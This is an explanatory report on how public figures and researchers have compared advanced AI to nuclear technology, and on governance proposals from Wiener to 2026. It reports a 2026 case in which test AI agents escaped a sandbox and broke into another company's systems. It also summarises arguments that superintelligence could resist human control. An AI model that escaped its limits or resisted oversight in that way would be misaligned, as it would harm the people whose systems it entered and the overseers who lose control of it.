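# Warnings that compare advanced AI to nuclear technology, and why they felt abstract to many people

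## What does it mean to say that AI needs the seriousness given to nuclear technology?

Since the 2010s, and far more often since 2023, researchers, company heads and public figures have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) calls for the seriousness that governments bring to nuclear technology. In 2024 the investor Warren Buffett gave one of the best-known versions, describing AI, like nuclear weapons, as a genie partly out of the bottle. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about governing AI. Yet many people outside the field found the warnings abstract, partly because the comparison combines several claims that a listener could accept or reject separately, and because it refers to institutions that most people have never had reason to learn about.

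Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the stronger ones that people expect to follow. Some warnings concern existing systems, while others concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed humans in nearly every intellectual task, including scientific invention and strategic planning. Researchers disagree about whether and when anyone will build it.

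The warnings describe two main ways AI could cause great harm. The more familiar is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to hurt others, for instance by getting its help to create a lethal and highly contagious virus. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not choose, and they cannot stop it. A limited case occurred between May and July 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) in an isolated software environment. Some of the agents found a way onto the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which OpenAI realised only afterwards. The graver warnings are about systems that people could not switch off even after they discovered the problem. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun answer that a machine will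 have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. A war that killed a hundred million people would be worse than any in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Someone who compares AI to nuclear war may have either scale of disaster in mind.

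### The institutions behind the phrase

Nuclear technology includes both bombs and power stations, and much of its politics comes from the overlap between them. A reactor that generates electricity can also produce plutonium for a weapon. Specialists call such technology dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. For eighty years governments have tried to get the electricity without the bombs, or at least without the bombs spreading.

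The boldest attempt to control nuclear technology came in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, when the financier and presidential adviser Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the world's uranium and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. Its inspectors would check for secret weapons programmes, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would start destroying its own weapons only after the plan had taken effect. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to keep America dominant, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. It wanted the weapons banned first and controls set up afterwards. Neither side gave way,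 and the Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946. By early 1947 the plan had failed, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

Its successor was more modest. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing American nuclear know-how with countries that promised not to build weapons, which led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. From the beginning the agency has had two jobs, which the IAEA's *History* sums up as promoting and controlling the atom. Its inspectors account for nuclear material and check that nobody diverts it to bombs, a routine called safeguards. Unlike the authority Baruch proposed, the IAEA does not own the world's uranium. Owning every mine was no longer workable anyway, because by the 1950s prospectors had found far more ore than anyone expected. Sharing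 know-how also had a drawback, as Summerscales lists India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance and went on to build weapons.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, made inspection a treaty obligation. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the IAEA verify this. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers commit to the goal of disarmament. According to the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 191 states have joined, more than have ratified any other arms limitation agreement. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

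Washington and Moscow also made arrangements with each other. On 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a hotline, a direct communications link meant to prevent an accidental nuclear war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. They began negotiating over the weapons themselves in 1969 and had reached two agreements by May 1972, one of which restricted missile defences, according to the association's summary. START I followed in 1991. New START, which the two presidents signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, compared with about 12,000 at the height of the Cold War.

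The routine work under New START gives a fair idea of what nuclear seriousness involves day to day. The United States and Russia notified each other whenever they moved a nuclear weapon, and they exchanged more than 25,000 such notices in fifteen years, according to experts in NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). They also inspected each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases.

Governments license reactors within their own borders. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975, does this. Under modern nuclear safety regulation, operators have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, so the regulator does not have to wait for an accident and then prove fault. Special liability laws determine who pays if an accident happens. Hatz found a recent and fairly optimistic group of studies that recommend similar rules for AI developers.

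None of this stopped the arms race. By Summerscales's account, the two superpowers drove world production to well over 50,000 nuclear weapons between the early 1950s and the mid-1980s, and nine states still held 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Parts of the system are now failing. New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without any agreed limit for the first time in decades. In May, an NPT review conference ended without a final text, the third in a row to do so, as Geo News reported in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), although the treaty remains in force. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen that November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised talks on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea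 Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A demand that governments treat AI as they treat nuclear weapons is therefore best read as an appeal to what they built between the 1950s and 2010, because their conduct in 2026 would be a poor model.

### Five claims in one comparison

People who liken AI to nuclear technology may be saying any of five things:

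- The harm could be as large. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and other notable figures signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- Nobody can uninvent the technology. This is the point of Buffett's genie.
- States will race for it. One proposal in Hatz's review imagines rival powers deterring each other from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the necessary computers, an idea its inventors named "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
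- It needs licensing, inspection and an international agency. OpenAI's leaders proposed an oversight body similar to the IAEA in 2023.
- Its makers bear a special responsibility. Anyone who calls the head of an AI company a new Oppenheimer is saying this, since Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos during the war, spent his last years lecturing on the responsibilities of scientists.

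The sorting is this report's own. Hatz divides the scholarship by the problem each author wants to solve: how societies first respond to a transformative technology, how states should handle the security risks, what international bodies to create, and how to regulate safety at home. Her list of the similarities scholars cite most often includes the scale of the harm, dual use and strategic importance. It omits irreversibility and the makers' duties, though both matter a good deal in what public figures have said.

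The five claims need different kinds of support. The claim that the harm could match a nuclear war is a forecast, and only an account of how AI would cause such harm can back it up. The claim that nobody can uninvent AI is close to a truism. It is also true of the printing press, and on its own it gives no reason for alarm. The prediction of a race is about how governments behave, and it could come true even if AI proved fairly safe; the Americans and Soviets also raced to the moon, largely for prestige. The call for an agency is a recommendation, and it does not follow automatically from any of the others. A person could believe that AI is as dangerous as the bomb and still think that inspectors would be useless against it. The claim about the makers' responsibility is a moral judgement, and it has some force even if the risk is modest.

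Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos whom Summerscales interviewed, asked, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" He said that people know these technologies are a threat without knowing what the implications are, worried about a "point of no return", and called for a broad international coalition to prevent runaway arms races. His remarks were mainly about racing and international control, and partly about irreversibility. He did not estimate how many people AI might kill, so a listener who took the comparison as a prediction of another Hiroshima would have misunderstood him.

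An inspectorate could still be useful for a technology that nobody can uninvent, if the technology depends on a material that can be controlled. Nuclear policy has taken this approach since 1946, controlling the material even if the knowledge spreads. In Summerscales's account, the historian Alex Wellerstein says that no amount of knowledge could produce an atomic bomb without raw uranium. A call for AI inspection therefore assumes that AI also depends on some scarce physical ingredient. The usual candidate is compute, meaning the processing power used to train and run AI and the chips that supply it. One of the main disputes about the comparison is how closely chips resemble uranium in this respect.

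### AI inside nuclear command systems

The use of AI in nuclear command systems is a separate concern from the comparison between AI and nuclear technology, though the two are described in similar words. Nuclear command systems are the sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and its leaders order a launch. Armed forces could use AI in them to interpret radar and satellite data, for example, or to advise a president who has minutes to decide. The fear is that a nuclear war could begin by mistake. A fairly modest program, far short of superintelligence, could cause one by misreading a signal, so someone can worry about this while regarding AI in general as no more dangerous than other software.

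In February 2026, Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warned in Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* that relations between nuclear states would become more prone to crisis without the transparency that arms control provides, and that AI in particular would make this worse. He feared nuclear war itself, whereas the nuclear comparison mentions it only to show how serious the risks of AI could be. Hatz makes a similar distinction, and her review excludes any work that argues for extending existing law to AI weapons or to AI in military decision support.

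The remedies also differ. A promise by the nuclear powers to leave every launch decision to a human would address the danger in command systems, but not the danger of an engineered virus or a system that its developers could not shut down. It is not always clear which problem an official statement addresses. After the Shenzhen summit, Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but The Korea Times reported no further detail about their purpose.

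## Who compared AI to nuclear technology before 2023, and what did they mean?

Some of the best-known early warnings about AI, including an article that Stephen Hawking signed in 2014 and an open letter that thousands of people endorsed in 2015, do not compare it to nuclear technology. People who did make the comparison meant very different things by it. Bill Joy, a software engineer, used it in 2000 to argue that humanity should give up whole lines of research. Bill Gates made it in 2019 during a largely cheerful conversation about medicine and schools.

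### Wiener and the push-button war

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared a machine in charge of the launch button. His concern was nuclear command systems, but the article can easily be mistaken for an early comparison of AI to nuclear technology because it discusses both learning machines and a war that could wipe out humanity.

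Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. It used the record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to each feature of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the full control of their makers. People might eventually work out why a machine had done something, but by then it could be too late to repair the damage.

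In 1960, Norbert Wiener thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to program "the pushing of the button in a new push-button war", which readers at the time would have taken to mean a nuclear war. The machines would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. If a game's scoring rules left out something the country cared about, the machine could choose a policy that scored well but destroyed the country.

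Wiener also used the image of a genie, sixty-four years before Buffett did. He took it from the *Arabian Nights* and grouped it with other stories in which magic carries out a command too literally, such as the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. Wiener worried that a machine would carry out a badly stated purpose too fast for anyone to interrupt, while Buffett worried that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle.

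Wiener wanted scientists to think hard about where their inventions might lead, and to stop assuming that faster progress is always better. He did not propose a treaty or an inspectorate. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new developments. Later writers often invoked Oppenheimer to make the same point about inventors' responsibility to the public, but Wiener's 1960 article does not mention the people who built the bomb.

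### Joy's essay of 2000

Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large American computer company, made all five claims that the nuclear comparison can contain. *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), his essay in *Wired* magazine, is about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines as intelligent as people. He expected computers powerful enough for such machines by about 2030. AI is only part of his argument, and much of the essay concerns engineered plagues and self-copying nanomachines.

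On the scale of harm, he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. On irreversibility, he wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining, and that anyone can copy them once they are out. He also used Buffett's image, complaining that scientists began meeting regularly on arms control only about fifteen years after "the nuclear genie was out of the bottle". He thought an arms race over the new technologies was perhaps the greatest risk, because such a race is very hard to end.

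Joy spent several pages on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The physicists had joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered, some of them suggested stopping, but Oppenheimer argued for carrying on. Joy attributed this mostly to momentum, since the first test was nearly ready. The physicists had also worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Joy feared that money and competition would drive his own profession to behave as the war had driven the physicists.

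Yet he considered nuclear weapons the simpler problem. Building a bomb took rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and governments did the work in their own laboratories. Military uses were fairly easy to separate from commercial ones, and other countries could detect a test by measuring its radioactivity. Companies, by contrast, were developing the new technologies for profit, and he thought a small group would soon be able to do enormous harm without large facilities or rare materials. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Machines that could copy themselves added to the danger because they might spread out of control, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

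Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, in which humanity would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He took his precedent from biological weapons rather than nuclear ones. The United States had given up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy wanted similar verification on a far larger scale, covering online activity as well as physical sites. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues' dangerous work even if doing so ended their own careers.

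Joy's diagnosis makes his remedy very hard to carry out. If knowledge is all that a dangerous group needs, inspectors have no mine or enrichment plant to watch and would have to monitor research itself. Joy saw that companies would resist giving up their secrets and that people would object to losing privacy. He suggested new protections for intellectual property but did not explain how an inspector would tell forbidden research from permitted research. His account also fits AI only partly, because training the most capable models takes far more compute than a small group has. Once a model exists, though, its weights (the numbers that make it up) are a computer file that can spread much as Joy feared ideas would.

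### Musk's post, and two warnings without a bomb

The best-known comparison of the 2010s was a Twitter post by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. On 3 August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also reproduced a second post from that day, in which Musk hoped that humans were not merely the "boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

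Musk was making a claim about scale, which he hedged with "potentially". His post left out two ideas that a reader needed to see why anyone would call AI *more* dangerous than nuclear weapons. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines of superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, so their abilities might far exceed ours. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could have reason to resist human control whatever its final goal was. A warhead has no plans of its own, and a government that owns one can decide never to fire it, but if Good and Bostrom were right, the owners of a superintelligence might be unable to control what it did.

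Thousands of people shared or liked the post, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Presumably many of them never read the book, so they saw the comparison without the reasoning behind it and had to judge it largely by Musk's reputation.

Speaking to students at MIT that October, Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and likened developing it to "summoning the demon", according to Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reports that he also said governments should begin to regulate AI development, whereas in August he had asked only for care. It also reports his remark that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would look like a puppy beside what was possible. The reported October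 remarks include no design for a regulator, whether modelled on nuclear regulation or not.

Hawking's article had appeared in The Independent in May 2014, three months before Musk's post. He wrote it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four warned that creating AI could be the biggest event in human history and also the last. They imagined AI outsmarting financial markets and developing weapons that humans could not understand. They wrote that its long-term effects would depend on "whether it can be controlled at all". They credited Good with the idea of machines that improve themselves.

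Their warning was about the scale of harm and loss of control, and it was as grave as Musk's. But the word "nuclear" appears only in the biographical note, in a description of Wilczek's Nobel Prize-winning work on the strong nuclear force. They did mention an "IT arms race", by which they meant heavy investment in products such as self-driving cars and digital assistants. They mainly compared AI to the arrival of aliens, asking whether humanity would simply offer to leave the lights on if a superior civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. They complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, and asked readers to consider what they could do to improve the odds.

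The open letter of January 2015 was much milder. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced it on 11 January (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The text, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), calls for work on making AI systems "do what we want them to do" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". Its signatories asked for research on subjects from computer security to law and economics, not for regulation or an international agency. The letter does not mention extinction or nuclear weapons.

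More than 70 scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign the letter, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Thousands eventually signed, including Hawking, Musk, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the sceptic LeCun. The mild wording probably helped, because a researcher could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many shared Hawking's fears, and no evidence of how many would have accepted Musk's comparison.

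### Gates and Russell

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made his comparison in March 2019 at the opening of an AI institute at Stanford University. Two young women who had attended a Stanford AI programme for students asked him about the ethical challenges. "The world hasn't had that many technologies that are both promising and dangerous," he answered, and gave nuclear energy and nuclear weapons as examples.

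In the student newspaper The Stanford Daily's report, *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (2019), Gates follows the remark with "so far so good". Stanford HAI's own account, *Bill Gates joins graduates of Stanford AI4ALL in a fireside chat* (2019), leaves those words out, and the remark sounds more solemn without them. In both versions, Gates spent more of his time on what AI could do for poor countries. He said researchers had used machine learning to discover that a two-cent antibiotic given once a year could save a hundred thousand children's lives.

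Gates was describing dual use. He did not say how much harm AI might do or predict a race between states, and he did not ask for controls in either account. He did notice the same change as Joy. The Stanford Daily explained that governments had built nuclear technology almost entirely by themselves, while universities and private companies were leading in AI. Gates said that governments therefore did not see AI coming as they had earlier technologies. Joy had drawn an alarming conclusion from this change, but Gates went on to talk about health and education.

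Russell, the computer scientist who had written with Hawking, did draw on nuclear history. From 2014 he often told the story of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story to argue that eminent scientists can be confidently wrong about what their own field will soon make possible, so their doubts are a poor reason to put off work on safety. He also compared an unlimited supply of intelligence with an unlimited supply of energy, since both look wonderful until one considers the risks. He did not think nuclear regulation would be easy to apply to AI, because it deals with objects and materials, whereas AI is software. He mainly wanted researchers to design AI differently, so that it stays under human control.

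### What language researchers thought in 2022

In May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots, and used nuclear war as a measure of how severe an AI catastrophe could be. It asked them to agree or disagree with 32 statements. One was that the decisions of AI systems could plausibly lead, before the century ends, to a disaster no less severe than an all-out nuclear war. The statement did not include a probability.

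Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed at least weakly. The survey offered no neutral answer, and the percentage excludes anyone who called the question ill-posed or felt too poorly informed to judge. Agreement was higher among women (46 percent) and people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority in the field (53 percent). Many more respondents overall, 73 percent, thought automation could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

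The sample was small and skewed. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to the target group, researchers with at least two recent publications in the field's main venues. That was about 5 percent of the 6,323 people who qualified. About 58 percent of respondents were in the United States and 3 percent in China, compared with 35 percent and 9 percent of the members of the field's professional association. Respondents most often heard about the survey on Twitter, which Michael and colleagues considered one of the largest sources of bias. People who follow arguments about AI on social media may well have had stronger views on catastrophe than other researchers.

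This question drew a lot of criticism from respondents. Some said the comparison to all-out nuclear war was far too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder version, so Michael and colleagues suspected that the 36 percent figure understated serious concern about AI's negative effects. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the system.

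The wording also mixes different dangers. Someone worried only about AI in nuclear command systems could agree, while someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus might disagree because the terrorists would be making the decision. Not everyone who agreed was impressed by their field's progress. Agreement was weakly correlated with the opinion that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value. The survey is good evidence that a substantial minority of its respondents would not rule out a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war, but it doesn't show how likely they thought one was or whether they wanted AI governed like nuclear technology.

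### How people received the warnings

Joy found even well-informed people hard to alarm. His friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, said that if humans merged with robots, the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Others told Joy that experts had written about all this before. He thought people who said this were treating awareness of a danger as if it were a response to it.

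In a reply to his essay, the technology writers John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid used nuclear history to argue against him. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had predicted a miniature nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse, and that each side waited to say "I told you so". This is a fair warning about confident predictions, but it works better against the enthusiasts, whose home reactors never arrived. Nobody has yet fought an all-out nuclear war, but that could be due to luck or to decades of arms control, and it does not prove that the pessimists were wrong about the danger.

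Musk, by contrast, was famous. The Christian Science Monitor noted that his post would have been easy to dismiss as melodrama or too much science fiction if its author had not been such a prominent inventor. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reported that he had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that news organisations around the world had covered the open letter calling for this research. People still had not agreed on whether AI belonged in the same category as nuclear weapons.

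The most quoted reply came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu. He said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought killer robots might be possible in the far future, but that the problem was too remote to work on. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without any thought for what they would breathe when they got there. They disagreed about how early safety work has to start, which the size of the eventual danger does not settle. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 suggests that Ng was partly wrong. It involved no superintelligence, but it showed that keeping AI agents within their limits had become a practical problem eleven years after he spoke.

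## How did the comparison become a mainstream demand after 2023?

Before 2023, the people who compared AI to nuclear technology mostly spoke for themselves. In May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies named AI alongside nuclear war as a global risk in a public statement, and OpenAI proposed an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. American officials later used the same nuclear history to argue for building advanced AI as quickly as possible. By late 2026, the head of one of the leading companies was asking for a limit on how fast AI may improve, which is closer to arms control than to inspection.

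### A pause or an inspectorate

The first big appeal of 2023 did not compare AI to nuclear technology. In March, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They feared propaganda, the automation of jobs on a huge scale and a loss of control over civilisation. For precedents they pointed to human cloning and other biological research that scientists had held back from, much as Joy had looked to biological weapons in 2000. They also asked for independent audits and tracking of large concentrations of compute.

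The request was specific enough to give people plenty to disagree with, and the pause never happened. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Gates did not think asking one group to pause would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, thought six months was far too little. In Time magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt, and he wanted diplomats to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. Few people have taken the claim about scale that far.

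On 22 May 2023, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published their own plan, *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations. They argued against waiting for an accident before acting, because such systems might pose an existential risk. They gave nuclear energy as the usual historical example of such a technology, and synthetic biology as another.

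The three founders concluded that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA". The agency would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. The founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this workable. Companies could begin by following some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them before any international body existed.

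Under the proposal, companies would need no licences or audits for systems below the threshold, and the agency would have no say over what an AI was allowed to tell people. OpenAI described the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other internet technologies. It was therefore telling people who used ChatGPT in 2023 that the product was fairly ordinary, but that a successor they had never seen would need international inspectors.

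The founders also briefly suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the new agency's backing, to limit how much the capability of the most advanced AI grew each year. Three years later this became the main request, but in 2023 the founders were more interested in explaining why nobody should try to stop superintelligence altogether. They argued that the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of builders was rising, so a ban would require something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might fail. In their post, they made the claims about scale, irreversibility and control, and briefly demanded that AI companies meet an extremely high standard of responsibility.

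### The one-sentence statement

Eight days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. The 22-word statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, all signed it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most-cited computer scientists, also signed, along with more than 100 AI professors and specialists in subjects such as pandemics, climate and nuclear disarmament.

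The sentence doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction. A signatory might have been thinking of an engineered virus or of a system that nobody could switch off. The statement also gives no probability or date, so someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 could sign alongside someone who expected it in 2090. It names no policy either. A minister could respond with a research grant or a ban on large models, and either would count as making the risk a priority.

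These gaps were deliberate. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. According to an accompanying text, experts still found it hard to speak up about the most extreme risks. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that the signatories were not dismissing bias, misinformation or cyberattacks, and that societies could manage several risks at once.

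The statement worked very well as a way of collecting signatures. Altman and Gates signed it, though both had criticised the pause letter. Amodei signed it too, alongside people who wanted training to stop that spring. More than three years later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea of slowing AI down "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A second sentence about policy would probably have separated him from the signatories who wanted a pause. But because the statement was so short, readers outside the field got the conclusion without any of the reasoning.

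The statement listed the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside nuclear war. This did not mean that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war, but many people took it that way. The Washington Post's headline described a risk of extinction "on par with nukes". On 12 June, within two weeks of the statement, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war. He added that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only the UN's member states could create one. He thereby linked the comparison to OpenAI's request for an inspectorate. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, reposted the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully".

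### Nuclear history as a reason to hurry

People who accept that AI is like the atomic bomb may conclude that their own country should get it first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed that the country race to build advanced AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race to develop AI "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a September 2026 article on the security policy website War on the Rocks, gives both examples and describes the comparison with nuclear weapons as now ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and the media.

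These officials made only the claim about rivalry between states. They called for faster development, whereas OpenAI's founders had called for inspectors. Their comparison fits the history better in one respect, because the Manhattan Project was a race from the start. But it left out the failure of the Baruch Plan, which came after the United States had won that race.

### Red lines and a prohibition

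The large appeals of 2025 were more specific than the one-sentence statement and relied less on the comparison with nuclear weapons. On 22 September Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced a "global call for AI red lines" at the UN General Assembly. Its more than 200 signatories included Hinton, Bengio and ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to create an independent organisation to enforce the agreement.

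They left governments to choose the lines but suggested examples, such as designing biological weapons, mass surveillance, and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. They also listed the use of AI in nuclear warfare, which relates to the worry about nuclear command systems. The United States and China had already agreed in November 2024 that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be delegated to AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A wider agreement looked unlikely. Days after Ressa's speech, Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that Washington would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI.

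In October the Future of Life Institute went further with a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The 2023 pause letter had set a period of six months, but this prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely. The statement listed extinction among the dangers but did not mention nuclear weapons.

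### Amodei on chips and nuclear materials

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei made two nuclear comparisons and drew very different policies from them. He wrote that the best comparison for the time being was with cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted the US government to regulate AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

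Amodei wrote that, perhaps relatively soon, the most powerful AI systems might look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole. He said tougher rules might then be necessary but did not describe them. People who repeat the phrase tend to leave out these qualifications. For example, Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Affairs article, says he applies it to the most powerful models, without any "may" or "if".

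His other comparison was about present rivalry between states. In the essay's section on geopolitics, he described AI as something all future strategy would have to be built around, "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". He suggested that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He therefore wanted democracies to share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, and he supported bills in Congress to tighten existing American controls on sales to China.

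He had held this view of chips for some time. In an essay that January, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he argued that China was several years behind in mass-producing the best chips and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry during the critical period. The nuclear comparison added urgency to a policy he already favoured.

Amodei's plan resembles the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty because countries that met the coalition's standards would get the technology and its economic benefits. He hoped that the whole world would eventually join. But the Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, while his coalition would start with the democracies and treat China as the main country to keep out. The comparison about nuclear materials depends on how dangerous AI becomes to everybody, while the one about chips depends on how much power AI gives its owner, so a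 reader could accept either without the other.

### The demand for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. They used "automated AI development" to mean AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. They were asking for the means to slow this research, such as ways to verify an agreement, and the quoted request does not include an immediate slowdown.

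Others called for treaties or bans. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, argued in Foreign Affairs for "an AI equivalent to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty" and for safety principles negotiated with China. On the day Mallaby's article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development. Sanders was also promoting a bill to ban building more AI computing power in the United States. Free Beacon, which reported both proposals, said neither would work and pointed out that four more countries had acquired nuclear weapons since that treaty began.

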